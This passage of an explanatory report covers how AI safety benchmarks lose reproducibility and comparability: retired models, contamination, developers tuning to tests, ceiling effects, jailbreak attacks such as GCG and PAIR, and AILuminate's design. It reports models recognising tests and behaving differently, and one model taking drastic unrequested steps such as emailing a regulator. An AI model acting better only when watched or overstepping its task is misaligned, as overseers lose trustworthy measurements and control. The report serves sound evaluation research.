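Retired judge models cause the same problem. Sprigler and colleagues tried to reproduce three benchmarks and had to regrade one because its judge had been retired. In another, the original judge was still available and gave the same target models nearly the same scores as before. When the team had to substitute newer target models, some scores changed by more than a full point.

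Nobody has made a similar count for safety tests. Safety tests that use the same hosted models can't be rerun once those models are retired, so the figures from medicine are a reasonable guide to how soon that happens. The software engineering result may not apply to safety tests, because it depends more on how carefully researchers in that field share their materials.

### What each remedy can restore

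Dated snapshots stop a provider from quietly putting a new model behind a name, but only if the provider keeps its word, which outsiders can't check. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they scored offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. Anthropic came closest. It said it had tested the final snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions.

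Even with a snapshot, the product around the model can also change, and snapshots expire. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That would let Anthropic run an old model on a new test years later, but it doesn't let anyone else do so. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models limits research. The company kept Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026, but The Decoder reports that it has made no similar commitment for future models, because the cost grows with each model it keeps running.

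**Open weights** solve more of the problem, since anyone can download a model and keep a copy. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, regard open weights as sufficient for evaluating and comparing models, and closed models as sufficient only in principle. They still advise researchers to save a copy and record the hardware and software, which can change the replies. A template that fills in today's date can also change them. The four models that Sarkar's host withdrew were open, so someone with enough computing power could in theory run them again, though the largest model in that study had 675 billion parameters. Open weights don't help researchers recover a closed model, or the filters and instructions that a product added to an open one.

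Rerunning the old and new models together is the most direct remedy while both exist. It holds the prompts and the judge constant and supplies the missing 12% in the worked example. Kaplan recommends first comparing a model with itself, using two independent sets of replies. The two sets should differ only by chance, and the spread of that difference shows how small a real change the test could detect.

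Kaplan also argues that a judge's blind spots cancel out if they are the same before and after the change, though a new version with a different style may break that condition. Even a sound comparison can miss a change if it covers only one setting. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, which is the default, the model answered much like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew.

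**Shared anchor prompts** help when the old model is no longer available. The tester keeps some prompts from the old test in the new one and compares the models on those alone. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* did this with 14 prompts. Suppose the tests share 200 prompts, and the old model failed 15% of them and the new one fails 11%. The change of prompts can't explain the 4-point difference. But if one treats the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 11 points, so a useful anchor set has to be large. It also has to stay secret, and it can't show how the old model would have handled the new prompts.

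MLCommons grades each model by comparing its failure rate with that of a reference model. This only partly anchors the grades, because MLCommons picks the reference from the small models in the panel. A model that fails as often as the reference gets a "Good". If the next release used a reference that failed half as often, that model would drop to "Fair" without having changed.

A tester who has stored the old model's responses can separate the effect of a new judge from the effect of new prompts. In the worked example, the test accounted for 8 of the 12 points. If the new judge grades the old model's stored responses to the old prompts and gives 17% instead of 20%, then 3 of those 8 points come from the judge and the other 5 from the prompts. The tester still needs to run the old model on the new prompts to get the 12%.

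MLCommons plans a new judge, a new source of requests, more attacks and a different way of choosing models for version 1.1, so the next gap won't be directly comparable with 7.57 either. But it keeps the prompts and replies from version 1.0, and all eight models have open weights. If it regrades the old replies with the new judge and runs some of the old models on the new requests, readers can see how much of any change comes from the models.

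## What fixed prompts cost

Fixing the prompts removes one of these sources of variation. Every model gets the same questions every year, and another team can rerun the test. But a fixed set measures safety only as long as models treat its prompts the way they would treat similar requests from real users. Five problems can make that untrue. Some shift every model's score by about the same amount, which makes the scores wrong but preserves the ranking, while others favour particular models.

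### Contamination

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test prompts or close copies of them. Developers train models on web text, and people copy public benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, where the copies are hard to filter out. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even a benchmark with restricted access can leak into training data, for instance when one model is trained on another's output. It cites a 2024 finding that nearly all major models had been exposed to popular multilingual benchmarks, with contamination as high as 91.8%.

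Most of this evidence comes from capability tests, where a model that has seen the answer can repeat it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems it was given and none of ten recent ones. A safety prompt has no answer to memorise, and seeing the question alone in training doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to refuse it. A leak matters more when the training data also contains refusals to those questions, for example because someone posted a model's replies or the developer added the set to its safety training.

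How leaked test prompts affect rankings depends on which models trained on them. Suppose two successive models would each comply with 10% of fresh harmful requests. Between the two releases, 30% of the test prompts spread across the web with refusals attached, and the newer model learns to refuse all of those. It scores 7%, so its developer can report an improvement even though the model is no safer on fresh requests. If both models had trained on the leaked prompts, both would score 7%, which is too low, but the comparison between them would be correct. Newer models usually have newer training data, so contamination tends to make them look safer than their predecessors.

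*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) rated 26 popular benchmarks on five qualities, including longevity, and found that every one had significant risk in at least one quality. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites that work for the conclusion that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

### Tuning to the test

A developer can also deliberately train a model to do well on a test without having the exact prompts. Training on the same kinds of request, or against the same attacks, may be enough. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to withstand the GCG attack. R2D2 also holds up fairly well against attacks with the same objective, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. A test that used only GCG and similar attacks would rank R2D2 too high.

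MLCommons points out that some developers may train a system to recognise the look of a jailbreak and refuse it even when the request inside is harmless. Such a system can score better under attack than on plain requests. Testers could detect this by putting harmless requests in the same jailbreaks and counting the refusals.

Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best also inflates its score. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and published only the strongest. Chatbot Arena isn't a safety test, but safety scores can be inflated the same way. If 27 versions are equally safe and each score has an independent standard error of 0.6 points, the one with the best score will look about 1.2 points safer than it is. All these forms of tuning distort rankings by favoring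 the developers who tune most.

### Scores near the ceiling

A test can show little difference between models when nearly all of them pass nearly every prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives November 2025 scores on Stanford University's HELM Safety, which combines five tests and has a perfect score of 1.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 |
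|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

On four of the five tests, every score lies between 0.92 and 1.00. The remaining test, HarmBench, accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5's and Grok 4's average scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on two of the other four tests and fifth on another. GPT-5 already scores 0.98 on HarmBench, so the test can measure little further improvement.

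When models score near the ceiling of a test, their ranking becomes unreliable, even if their scores are correct, because the remaining differences are small enough for chance or a few judging errors to produce. A larger test helps, but the number of prompts needed rises quickly as failure rates fall. If one model fails 20% of prompts and another fails 10%, a tester using separate samples needs about 200 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the second model still fails half as often, but the tester needs about 4,700 prompts per model.

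### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, its score will understate how often it fails with real users. Fixed prompts probably make a test easier to recognize. Beyer and colleagues describe widely used sets as repetitive and blunt, consisting mostly of short single messages in English. A model may also have seen the prompts in training, labeled with the benchmark's name.

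The best recent evidence comes from longer, adaptive conversations. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on four models with 149 scenarios. They showed each model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test transcript half the time. GPT-5.5 picked the test transcript 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

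That shows what models can notice when asked, which is close to an upper limit on what they notice unprompted. Counting only the suspicions a model voices gives a lower limit. In earlier work that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of tests.

Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the target model criticise each of the auditor's moves in advance, so that the auditor could make them more lifelike. The models now picked the test transcript between 6% and 26% of the time. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5, so the gaps between the models also changed.

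Awareness may not be the cause, though. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the ordinary tests consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. In the realistic versions, it no longer took these steps, while Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm buried in routine work. As with Anthropic's earlier edits to Petri, making the scenarios more realistic also changed what they tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues add that current models rarely seem to game evaluations. Awareness could distort rankings if some models act on it more than others, but this experiment can't show how much, especially on fixed prompts.

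### Determined attackers

A fixed set of prompts gives a model's average failure rate over those prompts, but someone who badly wants a harmful answer will look for the prompts on which that model fails. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test for chatbots, yet every model tested did worse under adversarial prompts. In the later MLCommons jailbreak test, however, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack.

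*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploratory study in which the company PRISM Eval used software to revise prompts in response to the target model. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, so testing with only the unrevised prompts would have made the model look much safer than it was.

Fixed prompts also make rankings less reliable. PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. These results are preliminary and the published comparison covers three systems, but they fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o was the hardest of three OpenAI models to break with one attack and the easiest with another. Two models with the same score on a fixed set of prompts can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who adapts.

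### How AILuminate responds

AILuminate is the fullest attempt to keep the results of a fixed-prompt safety test trustworthy. For each language, it has two sets of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories. Developers can prepare with the *practice* set, while MLCommons keeps the *official* set secret and uses it for published grades. The counts have stayed about the same since the first version. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which uses version 1.4 of the safety test as its baseline, reports more than 24,000 prompts per language, about 12,000 of them in the practice set.

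MLCommons often calls the practice set public, but only a tenth of it, 1,200 prompts, is openly available. Developers have to request the rest. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes those 1,200 prompts as a sample of the official test, which would mean that a tenth of the secret set was public. This is probably a mistake, since MLCommons' FAQ and announcement and the paper by Ghosh and colleagues all place the prompts in the practice set.

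MLCommons drew its practice and official prompt sets at random from one pool, so a model that hasn't trained on the practice prompts should do about equally well on both. At a true failure rate of 4%, chance would rarely make the two scores differ by more than half a percentage point. A model that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it. But the same suppliers wrote both sets, sometimes as variants of shared starting prompts, so training on the practice set may also improve the official score. The gap between the scores would then reflect only part of the effect of that training.

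MLCommons also treats any change to the model, system prompt, temperature or filters as creating a different system, and a company can't advertise a grade for a version that MLCommons didn't test. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. The rules discourage tricks such as training a system to refuse every question on a hazard topic. But MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that refused everything could still get a top grade.

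The judge is a private panel of models. If it were public, a developer could build it into a chatbot as a filter, and the chatbot would get a perfect score while remaining unsafe wherever the judge makes mistakes. For the same reason, developers never see which official prompts their chatbots failed.

Finally, most grades are relative to a reference score, as in the jailbreak benchmark. For AILuminate, MLCommons takes the two safest systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the higher of their failure rates as the reference.

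| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | at most half the reference |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judge to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so it flags many harmless ones. They expect the relative grades to offset much of this, because the same bias affects the reference, but some of the distortion remains. Suppose the judge catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. Models then keep their order, but their grades move towards the middle. A model that truly fails on 1% of prompts scores 3.97%, and a reference that truly fails on 4% scores 6.88%. The true ratio is 0.25, a clear "Very Good", but the measured ratio is 0.58, which is only "Good". A model that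 truly fails on 12% moves from "Poor" to "Fair".

"Excellent" is harder still, since it allows only 12 bad replies in 12,000. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would reach that limit even if the model were perfectly safe. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned "Excellent" on that benchmark or on AILuminate version 1.0, and the judge may be part of the reason.

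AILuminate therefore deals well with contamination and partly with tuning. Its size helps distinguish systems with scores near the ceiling, but its five grades still group many systems together. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives "Very Good" to both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Gemma 2 9B. The design has no specific defence against evaluation awareness. Its prompts represent naive users and users with some knowledge of safeguards, but not determined attackers. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies.

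### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check secret prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in a supposedly harmful set only because they could read it. AILuminate's open sample reduces this problem. If 5% of the pool were faulty, a careful reader would find about 60 faulty prompts among the sample's 1,200. But outsiders still can't tell whether a particular model lost marks on a faulty prompt.

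Using secret prompts also risks exposing them. To test a hosted model, MLCommons has to send the prompts to the provider's computers, and a full official run sends all 12,000. Truong and colleagues note that the provider could log the prompts, which could then end up in later training data even if nobody intended it. A company whose hosted model has been tested may therefore have the prompts when it trains its next model, whereas the maker of an open model doesn't receive them if the tester runs the model on its own machines.

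Scale AI, a training-data supplier, runs private leaderboards called SEAL and excludes models that may already have been exposed to the prompts. MLCommons left closed models out of its jailbreak test, partly to control who keeps the data and partly because providers' terms may forbid such tests. This protects the prompts, but the results omit many of the models that buyers most want to compare.

The third drawback is that readers have to trust the test's owner. Truong and colleagues see a conflict of interest at Scale AI, because its training data could resemble its test questions and give its clients an advantage. They hold up the US standards agency NIST as a trustworthy owner, because it tests face-recognition software on secret images, sells no such software and publishes detailed reports. MLCommons lies in between. Employees of AI companies help develop AILuminate, and sponsors could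 choose to have their systems in the first published results. MLCommons answers that it uses an open process and several outside suppliers of prompts. It also keeps the full records of its jailbreak test for authorised auditors, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code, though a member isn't fully independent.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. This division is sensible, but they support it with economic theory and case studies, and don't measure how much secrecy reduces gaming. They also count scoring thresholds as content to hide. AILuminate publishes its grade thresholds, which seems better for a safety test because a buyer who doesn't know what "Good" means can't use the grade.

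### The work of keeping a comparison up to date

Frozen prompts save a lot of work. A table of 25 models and 10 attack methods has 250 results. With frozen prompts, adding a model takes 10 new results and adding a method takes 25. Replacing the prompts means redoing all 250, which is possible only if the old models still exist.

Researchers often lose this saving because they don't share a frozen set-up. Beyer and colleagues found papers whose tests used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often a subset chosen by an unexplained method. Anyone who wants to add a new model or method to the comparison must rerun every earlier one on the same subset, with the same settings and judge. Using fewer prompts reduces the work for each paper but, as Beyer and colleagues put it, the burden "shifts downstream" to the next team.

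The burden can be heavy. One run of a language model's network, which is enough to produce one token, is called a *forward pass*. With its usual settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes for each prompt, along with 500 of the reverse calculations that developers use in training. PAIR is cheaper, but by Beyer and colleagues' estimate it still takes up to 60,000 forward passes per prompt, without counting the judge's work:

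$$(60 + 60) \times 500 = 60{,}000$$

Here the target model and a second model each write up to 60 texts of 500 tokens. At these rates, running GCG on 300 requests against one new model takes about 77 million forward passes, and running it against all 25 models takes 1.9 billion.

Prewritten prompts need far less computing than GCG. If replies average 500 tokens, running all 12,000 official AILuminate prompts takes 6 million forward passes, about as many as GCG needs for 24 requests. Counting passes is a crude measure because some take more computing than others, but the difference explains why fixed-prompt tests can be so much larger.

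Beyer and colleagues also give the case for small sets, which let researchers with little money try ideas quickly. Fifty prompts are enough to show a very large effect. In one capability benchmark, the score on 100 carefully chosen questions closely predicted the score on more than 15,000. Small sets are much less useful for ranking similar models, because the margins of error are too wide.

### Four compromises

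Testers can **sample from a large frozen pool**, so that no single test exposes all the prompts. If each model gets its own random sample, the comparison is less precise because it loses most of the benefit of pairing, which nearly halved the standard error in the earlier example of two models on 200 prompts. If all models get the same sample, the comparison stays paired, but those prompts stop being useful sooner. Either way, repeated testing eventually exposes much of the pool. With 24,000 prompts and a fresh random 1,000 for each test, a provider that kept every prompt it received would hold about 64% of the pool after 24 tests.

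**Scheduled replacement with overlap** swaps some of the prompts at each release and keeps the rest as anchors. MLCommons holds reserve prompts for AILuminate that it can rotate in and can monitor for signs of tuning. Comparisons over long periods are weaker under this method because the tester has to link each release to the next through the shared prompts. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 2 points. The anchors are also the oldest prompts, so they are the most likely to have leaked.

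**Generated variants** change the wording or details of the same underlying requests for each test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* mentions JBDistill, which regenerates its prompts to resist contamination. With this method, the tester can no longer be sure that the test is equally hard each time and for each model. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, translation alone reversed a 7-point lead, so a new batch of variants could change a ranking even if the models stayed the same. A model that writes the variants may also make the test easier or harder for models in its own family. Developers can still tune their models to the underlying requests, which don't change.

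A **fixed core plus an adaptive part** is the only one of the four options that also tests how models withstand determined attackers. Every model answers the same secret core, which supports paired comparisons and, with rotation, comparisons over time. An auditor or attack program then searches for each model's weak points, with the same budget for every model. The tester loses the single score, because the two parts measure different things and any weighting would be arbitrary. The adaptive part also brings back unequal probing and most of the computing expense. These drawbacks are the most acceptable of the four for a claim that one model is safer than another, because a large core can settle close differences in ordinary use and a smaller adaptive test can catch failures that the core would miss.

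## What reproducibility standards ask for, and who disagrees

Other people can check a test result only if they know enough about how the test was run. Governments and companies published a good deal of guidance on this in 2026. Hardly any of it is binding, and the most detailed documents cover tests of what models can do, so safety testers have to adapt the advice themselves.

### The main documents

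NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and voluntary. The comment period ended on 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, and international guidance from July links to the draft.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers choosing what to measure, running the test and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton describe parts of it in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft identifies two sources of chance, the random sampling of replies and the choice of test items. It suggests publishing results for each item as well as totals, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It focuses on capabilities but says that many of the practices also suit other properties.

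NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions, is a finished report, but it offers methods and sets no requirements. NIST uses a family of regression models for the purpose. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ gets question $j$ right depends on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty $b_j$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j$$

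The analyst treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The wider the curve, the more a score could change with a new set of similar questions. NIST's CAISI tried the approach on 22 models and three capability benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A safety test could use the same equation for refusals. But this version assumes that a request that is hard for one model is hard for all, and the experiments on wording cast doubt on this. A safety tester would need to add a term for requests that are harder for a particular model.

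In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, which announced the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance advises outside evaluators to keep full logs from both the target model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

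The document leaves out most safety testing. It excludes tests of agents, adversarial tests of safeguards (even simple automated refusal tests), and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Anthropic defines a safety eval as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, so by that definition the guidance covers no safety evals.

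Most of the record-keeping advice would also apply to safety tests, but some of the other advice would not. For example, the document says that an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust the prompts to reduce refusals. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, that would change the behavior the test is meant to measure.

A post by ISED, Canada's innovation department and a member of the network, is more useful here because it covers all kinds of evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out the minimum evaluators should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators would share more when the system could do more damage.

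The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the thing under test and not a flaw in the procedure, and external validity means the result holds in real conditions. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law.

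According to Ryan, Anthropic recommended in November 2026 that developers check AI judges against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the configuration so that others can reproduce the results. These recommendations have no legal force. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that Anthropic favours simulated conversations, in which one model plays the user and reacts to the target model's answers. Two teams could follow all of this advice and reproduce the same procedure but still send different prompts, so they could expect similar scores only over many conversations.

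Under Anthropic's approach, a model also fails if it replies inappropriately at any point in a conversation, so conversation length is part of the attempt budget. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn fails about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of 20-turn ones. A report that follows this rule has to state the number of turns.

NIST has begun to cover one kind of test that the international document omits. In November it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system compared with, say, an internet search, and SI stands for super intelligence.

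### Formats, plans and software

A common format for results would save readers a lot of work. In July, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) offered draft templates through NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. For safety scores, the most useful part of such a template would be a failure rate for each kind of request, under shared definitions, so that readers could correct for differences in the mix of requests. But two companies could complete the template correctly and still not have measured the same thing, because their prompts could differ greatly in difficulty.

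*Preregistration* means settling the plan before collecting the data. The International Network considers it best practice, and describes a version in which the team reviews and approves both the experiments and a draft of the report before it starts work with the model. To see why this matters, suppose two models are equally safe and a tester scores them on Petri's 38 dimensions. On any one dimension, there's a 2.5% chance that the tester's preferred model will have a statistically significant lead by luck. The chance of at least one such lead is

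$$1 - 0.975^{38} = 62\%$$

if the dimensions are independent. They overlap, so the real figure is lower, but a tester who named one dimension beforehand would have kept it at 2.5%. The plan helps outsiders only if they can see it, or at least see proof of when the tester wrote it. A developer testing its own model may also know roughly how the results will look before it writes anything down.

Testers who adjust their prompts and settings as they go also need to keep the items used for adjustment separate from those used for the final score. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and saving the rest. This can make the final score much less precise. HarmBench has 400 requests, and if a model fails 10% of them, the standard error of that failure rate is 1.5 points. Keeping only 100 requests for the final score doubles it to 3 points. The Network calls its percentages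 a rule of thumb, and a tester who isn't tuning anything can use all 400 requests for the final score.

Shared testing software is the easiest of these proposals to adopt. The Network mentions Inspect and Moonshot, two programs that send prompts, handle errors and log results in a standard way. It also recommends numbering each version of a test so that a change in the first digit signals a significant change in design. Readers then know not to compare scores from versions 1.4 and 2.0 directly. However, any mistake in shared software, such as leaving the date unfixed, affects everyone who uses it.

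### Should testers publish harmful prompts?

Secret prompts protect a test from contamination, but outsiders can't check them for faults. The researchers at Princeton University want testers to publish more than the prompts, and ask NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. In transcripts from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final accuracy scores did not show.

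ISED also makes transparency the default but allows large exceptions. It warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook", and that some test sets contain detailed answers about weapons or cyberattacks. For public release, it prefers a description of how the testers built and checked the dataset, possibly with invented examples. Vetted governments and the model's developer could see more. It also recommends holding back part of any test set to limit contamination. How much to hold back is an open question, according to ISED, but it argues that only withholding a large proportion would reduce contamination substantially, because developers can generate new training data from whatever is public.

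Scale AI takes that line with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company's Max Fenkell says that holding the data out is what lets people trust the results. (CAISSI is the new name of CAISI.)

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the separate problems of misuse and contamination as one. A bare request such as "How can I read my partner's private messages?" teaches an attacker nothing, so publishing it risks only contamination. That risk largely ends when the tester retires the prompt, so the tester can publish it then. A prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards stays dangerous for as long as people use that model or similar ones, and a transcript with working instructions for a weapon stays dangerous indefinitely. Testers should share such prompts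 and transcripts only with vetted reviewers.

Delaying publication therefore loses little for ordinary requests. In the meantime, a tester can publish a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file of prompts. Anyone who receives the file later can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the prompts. But with delayed publication, a company may advertise its score for a year or two before outsiders discover that a tenth of the prompts were faulty.

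### One protocol or several?

A single protocol is easy to argue for while each company tests its own model in its own way. NIST has started a programme along these lines. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme tests models on data withheld from developers, with common metrics and scoring. Participation is voluntary, and the first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets.

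Another NIST draft takes the opposite approach and gives organisations a method for building their own assessments in place of "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The strongest demand for rules in the comments on NIST AI 800-2 came from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society groups. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they ask NIST to bring coherence to a fragmented landscape and to make tests for discrimination an explicit requirement in areas such as housing, lending and employment. (NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a requirement in it would bind only those who chose to follow it.)

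But the groups don't want a single method. When NFHA tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses, manual checks of the data found invented content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter therefore asks for human review, adversarial testing and field tests alongside benchmarks. It also argues that existing benchmarks weren't designed to catch this kind of steering, and that making one compulsory would not help catch it.

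ISED gives two reasons against strict standardisation, that it can encourage gaming and that it can limit innovation. A third reason is that if everyone must use the same judge and it misclassifies one model's way of refusing, every official comparison will contain the same error, with no rival test to expose it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* makes a practical case for using several methods, since no single protocol could do all three of the jobs it describes. The company uses fixed tests to track known problems from one model to the next, observations from training and real use to see behaviour in a wider range of settings, and AI agents to look for failures nobody has listed yet.

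The International Network proposes a sensible compromise: grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. A claim that one model is *safer* than another is usually about how both respond to the same treatment, so it leaves less room for tailored prompts. Several protocols can coexist if each has a name and a version number and nobody compares scores across them. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) makes a related request, that NIST recognise behavioural safety as a separate domain.

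### A ranking, or several scores with uncertainty?

A ranking doesn't show how close the scores are. ISED gives the example of two models that get 83 and 87 questions right out of 100. The 95% interval for the first score runs from 74% to 89%, which includes the second score, so there may be no reason to think either model is better.

That conclusion is right for 100 questions, but requiring that intervals not overlap is too strict in general. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals run from 80.7% to 85.3% and from 84.9% to 89.1%. They still overlap slightly, yet the gap is 2.5 standard errors, and a paired analysis might strengthen the evidence further. Testers should publish an interval for the gap itself.

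The Princeton University researchers object to any single number, even one with an interval. They want separate scores for four properties: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall measure of the first three properties had improved only marginally, a difference that a ranking by accuracy would have hidden.

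The best argument for rankings is that people have to choose between models. The Box Commons points out that test results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and that many of the people who use them aren't technical. A buyer with four scores for each of ten models will probably combine them, perhaps badly.

A test can also rank models usefully even when its scores are inaccurate. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but the models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. This is direct evidence, though it is a single finding about one kind of behaviour.

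The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a tester can publish the profile and then rank the models in groups. Two models go in the same group when the data don't show which is better. A model that is better than another on every property ranks higher however a reader weights the properties. If each model is better on some properties, the ranking depends on the weights, so the tester has to publish them.

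### Can claims about closed models count as science?

Sceptics such as Michaelov and colleagues have a good case, because outsiders can't keep a copy of a closed model or confirm which version answered. NFHA faced a similar problem in its housing test, where losing access to the judge model would have broken the whole pipeline. NFHA wants testers to have a written plan for replacing a judge.

On the other side, many sciences study events that nobody can repeat. Astronomers can't rerun a supernova, but several observatories can record the same one and publish their data. A test of a closed model can work in much the same way if two or more teams run it in the same weeks and keep their logs. But unlike a supernova, a closed model has an owner who profits from the result and can alter the model between tests, so independent teams matter even more than usual.

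Open weights wouldn't fix every weakness in these claims either. The article *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes developers for usually not explaining why their results indicate safety, especially when a model has scored highly on a test of dangerous abilities. Someone could reproduce such a result exactly and still not know whether the model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very difficult to use results to learn much about settings other than the ones tested. This difficulty applies to open and closed models alike.

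A dated claim about a closed model, such as "in October 2026 this version complied with 4% of these requests", can therefore be good science. Others cannot check a general claim about "the model" that comes with no version, date or stored replies.

### Who should be able to rerun a developer's test?

Developers argue for sharing some information with only a small group. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its findings, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions. The update also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

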